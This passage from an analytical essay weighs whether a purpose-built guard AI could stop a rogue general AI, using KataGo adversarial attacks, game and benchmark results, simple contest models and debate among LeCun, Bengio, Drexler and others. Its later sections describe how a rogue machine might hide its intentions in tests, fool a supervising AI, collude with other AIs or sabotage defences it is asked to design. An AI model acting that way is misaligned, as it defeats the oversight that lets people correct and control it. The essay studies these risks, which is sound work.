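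Ananda Kumar tested specialist agents at Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. One card eliminates whoever draws it, unless that player holds a card that defuses it. Two open-weight language models, which anyone can download, each played 4,000 games against 20 trained agents. The models received the same information as the agents, as text, and the same list of legal moves. Qwen3-30B lost 8.5 games for every one it won, and Gemma-4-31B lost 6.5.

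Part of the reason was a single tactic. A player who owes extra turns can sometimes pass them all to the opponent and add two more. The trained agents did this in 31.9% of their attacks, Gemma in 3.7% and Qwen in 0.6%, although the language models' instructions included the full rule. A program choosing moves at random did it more often than either language model.

The agents had practised for more than a million games, while the language models had only read the rules. Both models were also much weaker than the best general models of late 2026, which might have done better. Here too, general systems beat a specialist, a bot that followed handwritten rules for Exploding Kittens. Gemma won 84% of its games against the bot, and Qwen won 74%.

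### General models at programming and mathematics

The best-known result for the other side comes from programming contests. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o3 with o1-ioi, a version of the earlier model o1 that OpenAI trained further for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI's staff also designed a strategy for o1-ioi of generating thousands of possible programs for each part of a problem, grouping similar ones and choosing which to submit.

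Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, roughly average for a contestant. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. The later model o3 scored about 396 on the same problems with the normal limit and without the special strategy. It had learned useful techniques on its own, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

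This is a good example of the bitter lesson, because a hand-designed strategy lost to one that a model had learned. It is a poor test of LeCun's rule, because OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning than o1, so the two did not have matched resources. The specialised o1-ioi also beat o1, the general model it was built from. On the contest site Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673, o1-ioi with its full strategy 2214, and o3 2724. Specialising o1 therefore raised its rating by 541 points, slightly more than the 510 points separating o1-ioi from o3. A specialised version of o3 might have been better still.

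Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold, and both worked in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI described its model as general-purpose. Google had given Gemini some extra training on mathematical problems, so its success was partly due to specialisation.

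By July 2026, general models were producing new mathematics. Someone working with Anthropic's Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain systems of equations can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example was very quick to check but that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. A narrow program that tried one possibility after another would therefore probably have failed. A better specialised system might have succeeded, but nobody had built one that solved the problem.

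The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 is hard to prepare a specialist system for, because it puts systems into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Adapting the set-up to a general model can evidently improve its score as much as building a new model would.

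### Which tasks favour which kind of system

The specialised systems won at games with fixed rules, where a program could practise as often as its designers liked and learn from every win or loss. Programming and mathematics also give clear feedback, since code either passes its tests or fails, but each new problem may call for a different idea. General models have done better there, perhaps because techniques from one problem often help with another.

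Torres Montoya (2018) makes the same distinction in *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*. A narrow solution can be more efficient than a general one as long as the problem's conditions stay within certain limits. A general system is worth the extra resources it needs when conditions are varied or unpredictable.

An example from Lattimore and Hutter shows how badly a learner can fail when conditions change. Each of the 16 four-digit binary strings, from 0000 to 1111, is labelled with its first digit. If a program is given only the first eight strings, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all of the remaining eight. If the program is given strings chosen at random, it will probably find the right rule.

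Something similar happened among Ananda Kumar's agents, even though the rules never changed. Some had mostly practised against earlier versions of themselves, while others had kept playing a fixed set of outside opponents. The second group did best against the language models, losing 7.3% of those games, but its members finished 16th, 17th and last out of 20 against the other trained agents. So a specialist can be well prepared for one kind of opponent and badly prepared for another in the same game. Programs trained against a single target are an extreme case of this.

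The better choice also depends on how quickly the problem changes. Suppose a general system solves 70% of a new kind of problem on the first day, and a specialist would solve 90% after a month of training. The specialist is clearly worth building if the problem stays the same for a year, but not if it changes every two weeks, because each change would come before the training finished.

### General systems that make or use specialists

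None of these comparisons let the general system use specialised tools. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues did not let any model consult a chess engine. A language model that could run Stockfish would play as well as Stockfish, as would a person using it. Mathematicians and AI companies already combine the two kinds of system. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a famous problem about waves. By the next day, the proof had been written in the language of Lean, a specialised proof-checking program.

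A general system can also help to create a specialist that outperforms it. Bhaskar and colleagues started QUEEN's training on GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations of 15,000 chess positions, and QUEEN ended up more than 600 points stronger than Sol. Sol's help turned out to be unnecessary, since a version that started from simple explanations generated by a conventional engine did even better in its first four rounds. People also designed the whole process, but a general system might learn to design and run such a process itself.

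Torres Montoya argued in 2018 that a general system can beat a narrow one only by creating a better narrow one. If he is right, LeCun's rule could be true in every contest and still give people little protection, because a rogue machine could use narrow systems of its own.

A general machine would be at some disadvantage, since it would have to use part of its computing power to decide what to do. Chess offers a rough way to estimate how much this would matter. Suppose both sides run the same engine, and each doubling of computing power adds 60 rating points. If the general machine reserved 10% of its power for other purposes, it would be about 9 points weaker and could expect to score 49%. If it reserved half, it would be 60 points weaker and could expect 41%. LeCun originally argued, in 2016, that the target would have other things to do. In this example, that gives the counter-system an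 advantage, but it would still be far from winning every time.

Relying on specialists would be much harder if no suitable one existed when the machine needed it. Ananda Kumar's agents played 1.25 million games in their main stage of training, which is possible with a card game on a computer. A machine already under attack might have neither the time nor a safe place to practise.

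## How a weaker player can beat a superhuman program

A program that practises against a single opponent may learn to beat that opponent almost every time and still play badly against everyone else. The clearest case is from the board game Go, where researchers trained a program that beat one of the world's strongest Go programs but lost to beginners. This result appeared several years after LeCun first proposed a counter-system and is probably the best experimental evidence for his idea.

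### Exploitability and non-transitive contests

Exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent can gain against a fixed strategy than against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, two perfect players average zero. If one player instead chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 per game. No other strategy gains more, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player with such a weakness can still have a good record against other opponents.

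Rock-paper-scissors is also non-transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. Elo ratings cannot describe a contest like this because they give each player a single number. If A is rated above B and B above C, the formula always favours A over C.

Modern Go programs learn mainly by playing against themselves, as Leela did in chess. An idealised form of this self-play leads to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but in practice self-play corrects only the mistakes that the program's own copies exploit. Some researchers had argued that games such as Go become more transitive as the players improve, so a program that beats every professional should rarely lose to a weak player.

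In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether a weaker player could beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can calculate exactly how exploitable KataGo is, meaning how well the best possible opponent would do against it. But any opponent that beats KataGo more often than not gives a minimum for that figure.

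### Training an opponent for KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Like Leela, KataGo combines a neural network with a search, and more search steps per move generally make it stronger.

Wang and colleagues trained their attacking program from scratch:

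1. **Play a frozen copy.** The attacker played against a version of KataGo that did not change, and learned only from its own side of each game. It was learning to beat KataGo rather than to play like it.
2. **Predict the replies.** When the attacker searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The researchers let it use the network on any position, but did not give it the numbers inside the network.
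3. **Raise the difficulty.** A beginner that loses every game learns very little, so the attacker first met an early, weaker version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to later versions, and then to versions that searched further.

The first attacker exploited a loophole in the computer rules by getting KataGo to pass when the game would end with the attacker ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

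They repeated the whole process against the repaired KataGo. The second attacker took just under 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it also beat the original version without the added rule:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 steps per move. Searching ten million steps would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The weaker player's win rate against KataGo at ten million steps comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is a winning record.

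The attacker used only 600 search steps per move. LeCun asked for a counter-system with computing power similar to its target's, but the attacker won with far less.

The attacker beat KataGo without being good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it earned a beginner's ranking after playing over 2,300 games against the public in a month on a Go server. KataGo beats the best humans, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker, so Go is not transitive even at a superhuman level.

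The experiment supports the case for training against a particular target, but it does not show that narrow programs beat general ones, because KataGo is itself a specialised system.

### The encirclement trick

The second attacker starts by building a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of its own stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save its stones with a simple move that even someone who had played for only a few months might find. Instead it plays elsewhere, and its estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until just before it loses the whole ring.

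KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested that such programs misjudge groups that form a loop, which are rare in normal games. The researchers tested this by changing the colour of one stone in a real position so that the loop was no longer complete. This made almost no difference to who was winning, but it dramatically changed the evaluations of many versions of KataGo.

People can use the trick too, because it is a plan rather than a memorised series of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, without computer help. Pelrine even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

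In the chess games at odds, people needed extra pieces to make up for the engine's greater skill. Pelrine could give the program an advantage big enough that it would usually decide the game, and still win, because he knew about one serious weakness.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained the trick. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then let the attacker resume training against the new version, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%, with only 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. It still used the encirclement trick, with slight changes.

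The researchers' "gift attack" exploited a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevented it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had already met. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, still won 81% of games at 512 search steps. It won only 4% at 4,096 steps, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some protection.

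The third defence was a new kind of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and this might have made it hard to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top professionals, but an attacker adapted to it won 78% of their games.

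| Defence | Defender's search steps per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Practice on known positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on known positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice on known positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
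| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR AI. Most of these results are well below the original 97%, so the defences made attacks harder, but only one row of the table looks safe.

Defending against any one attack took fairly little computing power. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences. But KataGo learned to recognise only particular versions of the ring, whereas a person who understands the trick can spot a new version at once. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself is unlikely to explore strange positions.

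### KataGo since 2024

Nobody seems to have published an attack on a version of KataGo newer than May 2024, and the program has changed a good deal since then. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that KataGo's new transformer network misreads fewer complicated fights. That is encouraging, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was also vulnerable to the ring attack, so the new design alone doesn't prove that the weakness is gone.

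In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap. The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly, but won the second by settling a large part of the board early and avoiding fights, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won the last game by 11.5 points, according to a Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

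Shin's wins seem to have come from good ordinary play rather than a trick, so they belong with the chess games played at odds. They also suggest that KataGo is less far ahead of the best humans than many people assumed, at least with only 20 seconds of thinking time. A weaker player can evidently win either with a head start or by knowing a weakness, but only Pelrine's method works when the player is behind.

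### Exploiters in other games

In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained programs for competitive Pokémon, in which each player commands a team of creatures with different abilities. They then trained an exploiter against each of their four strongest programs. After 3 million training steps, every exploiter was winning about 100% of its games.

They also recorded a non-transitive cycle among three of their programs. The first, which had practised against its own earlier versions, won 83 games to 17 against the second, which had started by imitating human players. The second beat the third, also by 83 to 17, but the third beat the first by 62 to 38. By the researchers' Elo ratings, the third program was 144 points weaker than the first and should have won only about 30 of those 100 games.

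These programs were easier targets than KataGo. The best of them won some games against an expert but only two out of five against a merely advanced player, and strong humans learned to beat it after enough games. The result shows that exploiters work outside Go, but not that they work against superhuman players there.

An attacker may not always need so much training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations where a game-playing program does badly. The method does not require training an opponent first.

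Some programs are designed to be hard to exploit. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. An opponent who knows a player's habits can guess where that player's hidden pieces are. Obscuro therefore computes an approximation of an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side could gain by changing only its own, and sometimes chooses at random among its best moves. It beat the top-ranked human 16–4.

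Zhang and Sandholm tested Obscuro against people and against programs that were trying to play well, but not against an opponent trained to exploit it. KataGo would also have passed a test against people and ordinary programs. Obscuro's method is a better reason for confidence than its score, but its search is only approximate, and an opponent trained to exploit it might find weaknesses.

### How reliable general models are

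Nobody has run an experiment like the one on KataGo against a leading general model in an open-ended conflict. The nearest evidence is about whether such models have weak spots. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants.

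The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then counted a group of four variants as passed only if a model answered each variant correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers out of 16. By that measure, the same five models averaged 86%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in ninth place, fell from 93% to 74%.

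Some drop was inevitable, because a model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly each time would get 16 in a row right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

A mistake that happens every time is far more useful to an attacker than a random one. Several models also tended to fail on the same question. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three together produced only 11. Go programs similarly shared a weakness, which is why a trick learned from KataGo worked on other programs.

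The exam makes models look worse than they usually are, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering 91% correctly on a single try even after the researchers dropped every question that more than one of its four human testers missed. Models made most of their mistakes when looking at pictures, which people found easiest, and almost never failed at the logic puzzles that people found hardest. A person might therefore notice an opening that a much more capable machine missed, but the machine could find weaknesses in people just as well.

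Kelly and colleagues measured ordinary reliability, where a model might miscount mugs but no opponent is trying to exploit the mistake. Their results make it likely that general models have exploitable weaknesses, but they don't measure how much damage an opponent could do with one.

### What the attack on KataGo depended on

The attackers had several advantages that people facing a hostile machine might lack:

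- KataGo stayed the same while they trained.
- They could lose as many practice games as necessary without suffering for it.
- They could run KataGo's network to find out what it would do.
- The rules were fixed, every game had a clear winner, and KataGo had to sit at the board and play.

Continued learning would help a machine defend itself, but it wouldn't make the machine safe. It might retrain after its first defeat, and the Go experiments suggest that repairing a known weakness takes much less effort than finding a new one. But they also show that a repair may not last. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a contest in which AI agents on both sides repeatedly rewrote programs to attack or defend a humanoid robot. When the defenders set a limit on how fast the robot could plausibly be moving, the attackers sent false position reports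 that implied speeds just below it. The final tests included 90 runs with attacks that had worked on an undefended robot, and the defence saved the mission in only 11 of them.

Unlimited practice would be much harder to arrange against a real machine. KataGo's attacker began with random moves and lost almost every game at first, but a failed attack on a real machine could alert it. People could practise safely only on a copy or a good simulation.

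The machine's developers might well have a copy, since they would have trained it. They could look for weaknesses before anything went wrong, much as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo. A machine that hid its intentions would make this harder, because its copies might behave well in every test and reveal nothing about how it would fight. If it later changed itself, the copy would be out of date. Without extra training, the program trained to beat KataGo won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. Pelrine did far better against unfamiliar programs because he understood why the trick worked. An old copy may therefore be more useful to people who can learn a general lesson from it than to a program that has memorised its habits.

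If the machine acted first, its opponent would lose the time it needs to train. Training the second attacker took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics chip of a type common at the time. With 1,000 such chips working in perfect parallel, it would take a little over two days, which is slow if the machine is already acting. Outside a game, the machine could also avoid facing its opponent, or attack the computers on which the opponent was training.

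These conditions favour whichever side can study the other in private, which might be the rogue machine. A guard machine would probably run in many places, behave consistently and change only when its owners updated it. If a rogue machine obtained a copy of the guard, it could practise against it millions of times before doing anything suspicious. Keeping the guard's code secret would help, but Pelrine had no access to the networks of the programs he beat.

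Training a guard against one target could also leave it weak against other opponents. The program trained to beat KataGo is the closest thing to LeCun's counter-system that anyone has built in Go, and almost any amateur could beat it. A rogue machine would not have to beat such a guard itself if it could send a different program or a person to do so.

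## Could a purpose-built machine stop a rogue one?

Unlike the program trained to beat KataGo, LeCun's counter-system would be a guard facing an opponent that nobody had chosen. His claim that it would "win every time" depends on five premises:

1. **Timing:** people have a working guard before the rogue machine can do irreversible harm.
2. **Matched resources:** the guard has about as much computing power as the rogue.
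3. **Narrowness:** stopping a general machine is a narrow task, so a specialist can do it efficiently.
4. **Divided effort:** the rogue has to spend some of its resources on other aims.
5. **Loyalty:** the guard does its job and does not turn against people.

LeCun stated the premises about resources, specialisation and divided effort. He assumed the premise about timing without stating it, and he discussed loyalty only after Russell and Bengio questioned it.

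### A simple model of the fight

Economists often model a contest by making each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effective effort. Suppose the guard has 1 unit of resources and, being a specialist, uses them 3 times as efficiently as the rogue. The rogue has *R* units but spends only half of them on defending itself. The guard's chance of winning is then:

*P* = 3 / (3 + 0.5*R*)

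| Rogue's resources (the guard has 1) | Guard's chance if the rogue spends half on defence | Guard's chance if the rogue spends everything on defence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 98% | 97% |
| 1 | 86% | 75% |
| 6 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 38% | 23% |
| 100 | 6% | 3% |

All these numbers are assumptions, but the model helps to compare the premises. With matched resources, the guard is a strong favourite. Its chance would fall to 50% if the rogue dropped everything else to defend itself and the guard were no more efficient. A tenfold disadvantage in resources alone would lower it to 38%, and the gap could easily be larger. LeCun's argument therefore depends mostly on matched resources, though he mentioned them only as a condition.

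Even with matched resources, the guard does not win every time. To have a 99% chance of winning, it would need to have about 16 times the rogue's resources or be about 50 times as efficient. It may also have to win more than once, and a guard that wins 86% of its fights has only about a 21% chance of beating ten rogue machines in a row.

LeCun could object that the model gives luck too large a role. Squaring each side's effective effort before comparing the two reduces the role of luck. The guard's chance of winning then rises to 97% when resources are equal, but drops to 26% when the rogue has ten times as much. Without luck, the guard would always beat a rogue with less than 6 times its resources and always lose to one with more. Reducing luck therefore strengthens LeCun's case when resources are equal, but also makes the outcome depend more on each side's resources.

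### Having a guard in time

LeCun told Ford that people who could build an AGI could probably also build a specialised machine to destroy it. The specialised machine would help only if they built it early enough, and they might not know what it had to defeat until the AGI existed.

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gives a better reason for optimism. Drexler expects very capable AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a spacecraft. Together they could match a superintelligence before anybody built a single independent agent with the same range. People could then use the services to prepare their defences before there was such an agent to oppose them. Drexler also expects warnings, because small failures usually come before large ones, as when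 small aircraft crashed before large aircraft did.

Much of the recent argument about timing concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, the leading AI wins the trust of the company that built it and of the US government, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely change. Yet the same scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

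Yudkowsky doubts that defences appear just because someone could build them. In the comments under Kokotajlo (2025), *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions brought on by conversations with a chatbot). Nobody had built one beforehand, though it would have been useful. His example suggests that people often don't fund protection until after harm has occurred. A defence against a rogue superintelligence would be especially hard to fund, since it would earn nothing until somebody needed it.

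### Keeping up with the rogue's resources

A rogue machine would probably start with a small part of the world's computing power. Drexler expects any single AI system to have far less capacity than all the others combined. He distinguishes "supercapabilities", which are enormous by present standards, from "superpowers" in Bostrom's sense, which exceed the combined abilities of everyone else. A superintelligent hacker in a world full of equally good defenders would have a supercapability but not a superpower.

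However, the balance could change quickly. Buterin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead gets bigger. If each machine's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its resources and the rogue starts 10% ahead, then by the time the guard has grown tenfold, the rogue has grown a hundredfold and is 11 times as large. In the model, this reduces the guard's chance from about 85% to 35%.

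Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, another commenter, disagreed about how long a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo thought that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because a machine would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. The effect of a lead depends heavily on how fast resources grow. If they double every six months, a six-month lead gives the rogue twice the guard's resources, and the guard still wins 75% of the time. If they double every month, the rogue has 64 times as much and the guard wins 9% of the time. Davidson's point about physical delays resembles Sotos's vulnerability window, but is less reassuring for harms that need only computers.

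If many companies were near the frontier, a large lead would be less likely, but it's possible that none of them would have a trustworthy guard system. Kokotajlo expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than three months, so the most careful company might fall behind.

### Is stopping a general machine a narrow task?

Many ways of stopping a rogue machine require no understanding of its plans, so the system that uses them can be far less intelligent than the machine. Cutting off the machine's electricity works whatever its goal is. Drexler points out that mathematical proofs already guarantee some security properties of practical operating systems. If engineers prove that one program cannot read another's memory, the proof holds against an attacker of any intelligence, as long as the hardware behaves as they assumed.

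A rogue machine with general intelligence can choose how to attack, which is a problem for a specialised guard. If the guard protects computer networks, the rogue can bribe an employee. If the guard watches for bribes, the rogue can start a lawsuit, spread a rumour or order chemicals through a company it controls. To decide whether a $40,000 payment to a laboratory is dangerous, the guard might need to know what the laboratory makes, what else the product could be used for, who owns the company that paid and whether the invoice is false. A guard that could answer such questions about every kind of transaction would have general intelligence in the ordinary sense, even if it had only one purpose.

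Drexler would not see this as a fatal problem, because he separates what a system knows from what it does. A translation program may need to know a great deal about the world, but its task is still only to translate. A guard could similarly know biology, finance and law without having any aim beyond security. That is a good answer to the worry that broad knowledge must bring broad aims. It supports LeCun's argument less, because that argument depends on specialisation making the guard more efficient. If broad knowledge reduced the guard's efficiency from 3 times the rogue's to 1.2 times, its chance of winning an equal fight would fall from 86% to 71%.

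People could instead build many specialised systems, each defending against one kind of attack. Some attacks would not fit within any one system's coverage, such as a theft of medical data that is later used for blackmail. A person or machine with broader abilities would have to notice the connection. A rogue machine that could build its own specialised systems would also have to coordinate them, but it wouldn't have to work out what the plan was.

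### Divided effort, attack and defence

In LeCun's 2016 version, the rogue is at a disadvantage because it has to take over the world while the guard only has to fight. A patient rogue could postpone its other aims until it had dealt with the guard, which would reduce the guard's chance from 86% to 75%. The rogue's other activities might also make it stronger. Suppose it put half its effort into acquiring money and computers, and so doubled its resources every month while the guard's stayed the same. After three months it would have 8 times as much as the guard, whose chance would be down to 43% even though the rogue was still dividing its effort.

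The guard would have to divide its effort too if it was protecting people as well as fighting, because it would have to cover every target while the rogue chose when and where to attack. Suppose the guard has 100 units of resources and spreads them equally over ten power stations. A rogue with only 20 units could use them all against one station, where it would have twice the guard's resources.

This asymmetry could help LeCun's guard, since it is supposed to attack. The rogue would have to defend every computer it was running on, while the guard could attack the weakest. But this advantage lasts only while the guard can find the rogue. If the rogue had 200 hidden copies and the guard had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the guard would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and any survivor could make more. Hunting the rogue and protecting against it are therefore different problems,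 and LeCun's guard has to do both unless it wins before the rogue has harmed anyone.

Researchers study such problems under the name "offence-defence balance". *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes it as a comparison of how much each side has to invest to win. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the term can also refer to how much damage an attack does or how difficult it is. These measures can differ, because a cheap and easy attack may do little harm.

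*Uplifted Attackers* describes work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In computer security, any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any one of them, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses.

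| Each side's chance of finding a flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that it has at least one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides get better tools, the attacker benefits first and the defender later. One flaw may be enough to let the attacker in, so the defender has to be extremely thorough. Real programs are also harder to protect than a program that never changes, because developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws.

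Defenders may have worse prospects outside software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's review of several kinds of military technology, the effect of extra investment varied greatly. Missiles, for example, probably favour the attacker. The paper adds that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a poison designed by a weaker model. This example is difficult for LeCun's argument, because the defensive system could be more specialised and better equipped than the rogue one and still fail. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biology currently favours offence, and warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive AI.

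### Would the guard stay loyal?

When Zador proposed protector robots in 2019, Russell replied that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would presumably approve. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio took this to mean that people could end up worse off with the guards, because the guards would have weapons and could have the same faulty goals as the machines they were watching.

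This objection holds if the guard is nearly as likely to go rogue as the machine it guards against. Suppose a general machine has a 1% chance of going rogue and causing a catastrophe unless a guard stops it. A guard that wins 86% of the time reduces that risk to 0.14%. But if the guard also has a 1% chance of going rogue, with nothing to stop it, the total risk is 1.14%, higher than with no guard. If the guard's own chance is only 0.1%, the total falls to 0.24%, and building it is worthwhile. A narrow guard might be safe enough, since a program that can only disconnect servers has few ways to harm people directly. A guard with broad knowledge, fast reactions and weapons would be more likely to win but harder to trust.

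Under LeCun's rule, the guards would act as a police force with jurisdiction only over machines. This would limit the damage if they obeyed it, but guards with faulty goals might not. Even guards that obeyed the rule could harm people, because people depend on AI systems. Suppose a guard checks a million systems, one of which is rogue, and judges each correctly 99.9% of the time. It will probably catch the rogue system, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. If it shut down one that ran a hospital's equipment, patients could die.

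LeCun also proposed using AI to supervise a machine's goals. He wrote that if people could build an AI that frustrated their attempts to give it safe objectives, they could build an equally powerful one to set those objectives. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real examples, such as photographs, from fakes produced by a generator. Bengio replied that such learned critics tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning, the generator settles on one kind of output that the discriminator accepts. A rogue machine might likewise discover what its supervisor would accept. Continuing to train the supervisor would help, as it did for KataGo, but the defended versions of KataGo still lost to new variations of an old trick.

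The guard and the rogue could also go wrong together. Abram Demski, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, argued that companies all train AIs with similar methods and similar data, so even hundreds of companies might not produce AIs that check one another. In *AI 2027* the best AIs have formed a coalition, and people would be asking its members to invent the defences against it, which they could deliberately do badly. Davidson suggested asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising defences and comparing it with the AI's list, since a good idea the AI had left out would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission proved. He compared it to OpenAI's failure to pioneer certain reforms of its own governance, which most people do not take as evidence of bad intentions.

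Shared faults would be a particular problem for LeCun's later idea of an AI police force. If its members were very similar, a rogue that learned to deceive one could probably deceive the rest. A force whose members came from different developers, were trained on different data and had little contact with one another would be safer. Drexler recommends this kind of diversity and thinks collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt.

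### Many defences instead of one guard

Drexler shares LeCun's aim but would prepare defences before any emergency rather than rely on a duel between machines. In a long design competition, one team of AI services would invent attacks and the other would invent defences. The organisers could bias the simulations in favour of the attackers, then give the real defences far more resources than they seemed to need. Security services would then watch for dangerous physical capabilities, such as a factory that could make weapons, and step in early. The plan deliberately gives people's side more resources than a rogue machine would have. In the contest model, a guard with ten times the rogue's resources wins 98% of the time.

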